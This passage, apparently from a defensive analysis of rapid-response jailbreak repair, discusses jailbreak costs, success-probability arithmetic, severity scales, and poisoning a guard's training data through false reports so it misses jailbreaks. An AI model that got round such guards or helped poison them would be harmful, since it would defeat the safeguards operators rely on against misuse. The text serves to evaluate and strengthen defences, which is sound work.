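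A few-shot benchmark could also report how much a repair raises the dollar cost of a jailbreak, which would be easier to relate to real attackers than an attack success rate on stored prompts. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of reliably jailbreaking a model into helping with serious attacks varies more than a hundredfold across four leading models. FAR.AI's testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000.

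### When one success is enough

The delay model treats all successes as similarly harmful. If a single success could be catastrophic, the operator needs to know the chance that at least one attack succeeds. Assuming 100 independent attempts a day, a repaired system with an ASR of 2% has an 87% chance of at least one success on any given day. With an ASR of 0.5%, the chance is 39%.

For a 95% chance of no successes in 90 days, the attack success rate would have to be about one in 175,000. A test in which all 600 attacks fail rules out only rates above roughly one in 200. Even a perfect score on RapidResponseBench is therefore almost no evidence that a system is safe enough for this kind of threat.

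Rapid response is better suited to harm that takes a long time to prepare. Clymer and colleagues define a misuse attempt as a novice spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. If the novice needed the model's help throughout, a repair on day 1 would interrupt them, but a repair on day 14 might come after they had most of what they wanted. The two weeks are part of the definition, and real attackers may need more or less time.

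Before relying on rapid response, an operator has to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has drafted a scale for cyber jailbreaks that runs from 0 to 4, with each level several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into a working attack, and how easy it is to find. Assessors may raise the level if a fix isn't likely soon, which makes sense because a long delay allows more harm.

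People can still disagree about the inputs. Anthropic says the Fable 5 jailbreak exposed no unusual abilities, because several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Before Anthropic published that analysis, CNAS described the severity as contested and said the government was relying on a partner it considered highly credible. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers also have a reason to rate jailbreaks of their own models as minor.

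### False reports

Accepting more reports should reveal jailbreaks sooner, but it also gives attackers a way to influence the repair. Huang and colleagues found that corrupting 1% of a guard's training data could make it block up to 100% of certain harmless prompts, or miss up to 96% of certain jailbreaks.

Benchmarks that supply only genuine jailbreak examples can't test how false reports affect a defence. A tester could add a few false reports to the examples and measure how much the attack success rate and the benign refusal rate change. Defences that learn most from a single example might be affected most, so the ranking could differ from the one on clean data.

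Ming and colleagues argue that having a person confirm each threat makes Sangfor's process hard to poison. In the delay model, every hour of checking allows about two more successful attacks, so a two-hour review allows about four. That seems acceptable, given how much damage a corrupted guard could do. But a reviewer who confirms that a jailbreak works hasn't shown that it is safe to train on. The operator should also test the repaired guard on older attacks and a wide range of harmless prompts, and keep the previous version as a fallback.

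### A checklist for published claims

1. How many examples did the defender see for each strategy, and did anyone use other attacks or test scores to choose the settings?
2. Were the test attacks in-distribution, variants, or from unseen strategies, and how many strategies were there?
3. Could the attackers study the repaired system, and how long did they have?
4. What were the ASRs before and after the repair, how many attempts did the tester make, and did people check the judge's verdicts?
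5. How many ordinary and near-miss benign prompts does the repaired system refuse at the same operating point?
6. How long did the repair take, counting from the first successful attack instead of the first report?
7. What evidence is there that the operator would notice a new attack at all?
8. Who checks reports before they become training data?
9. How much harm could one success do, and can the operator restrict access while the repair is unfinished?
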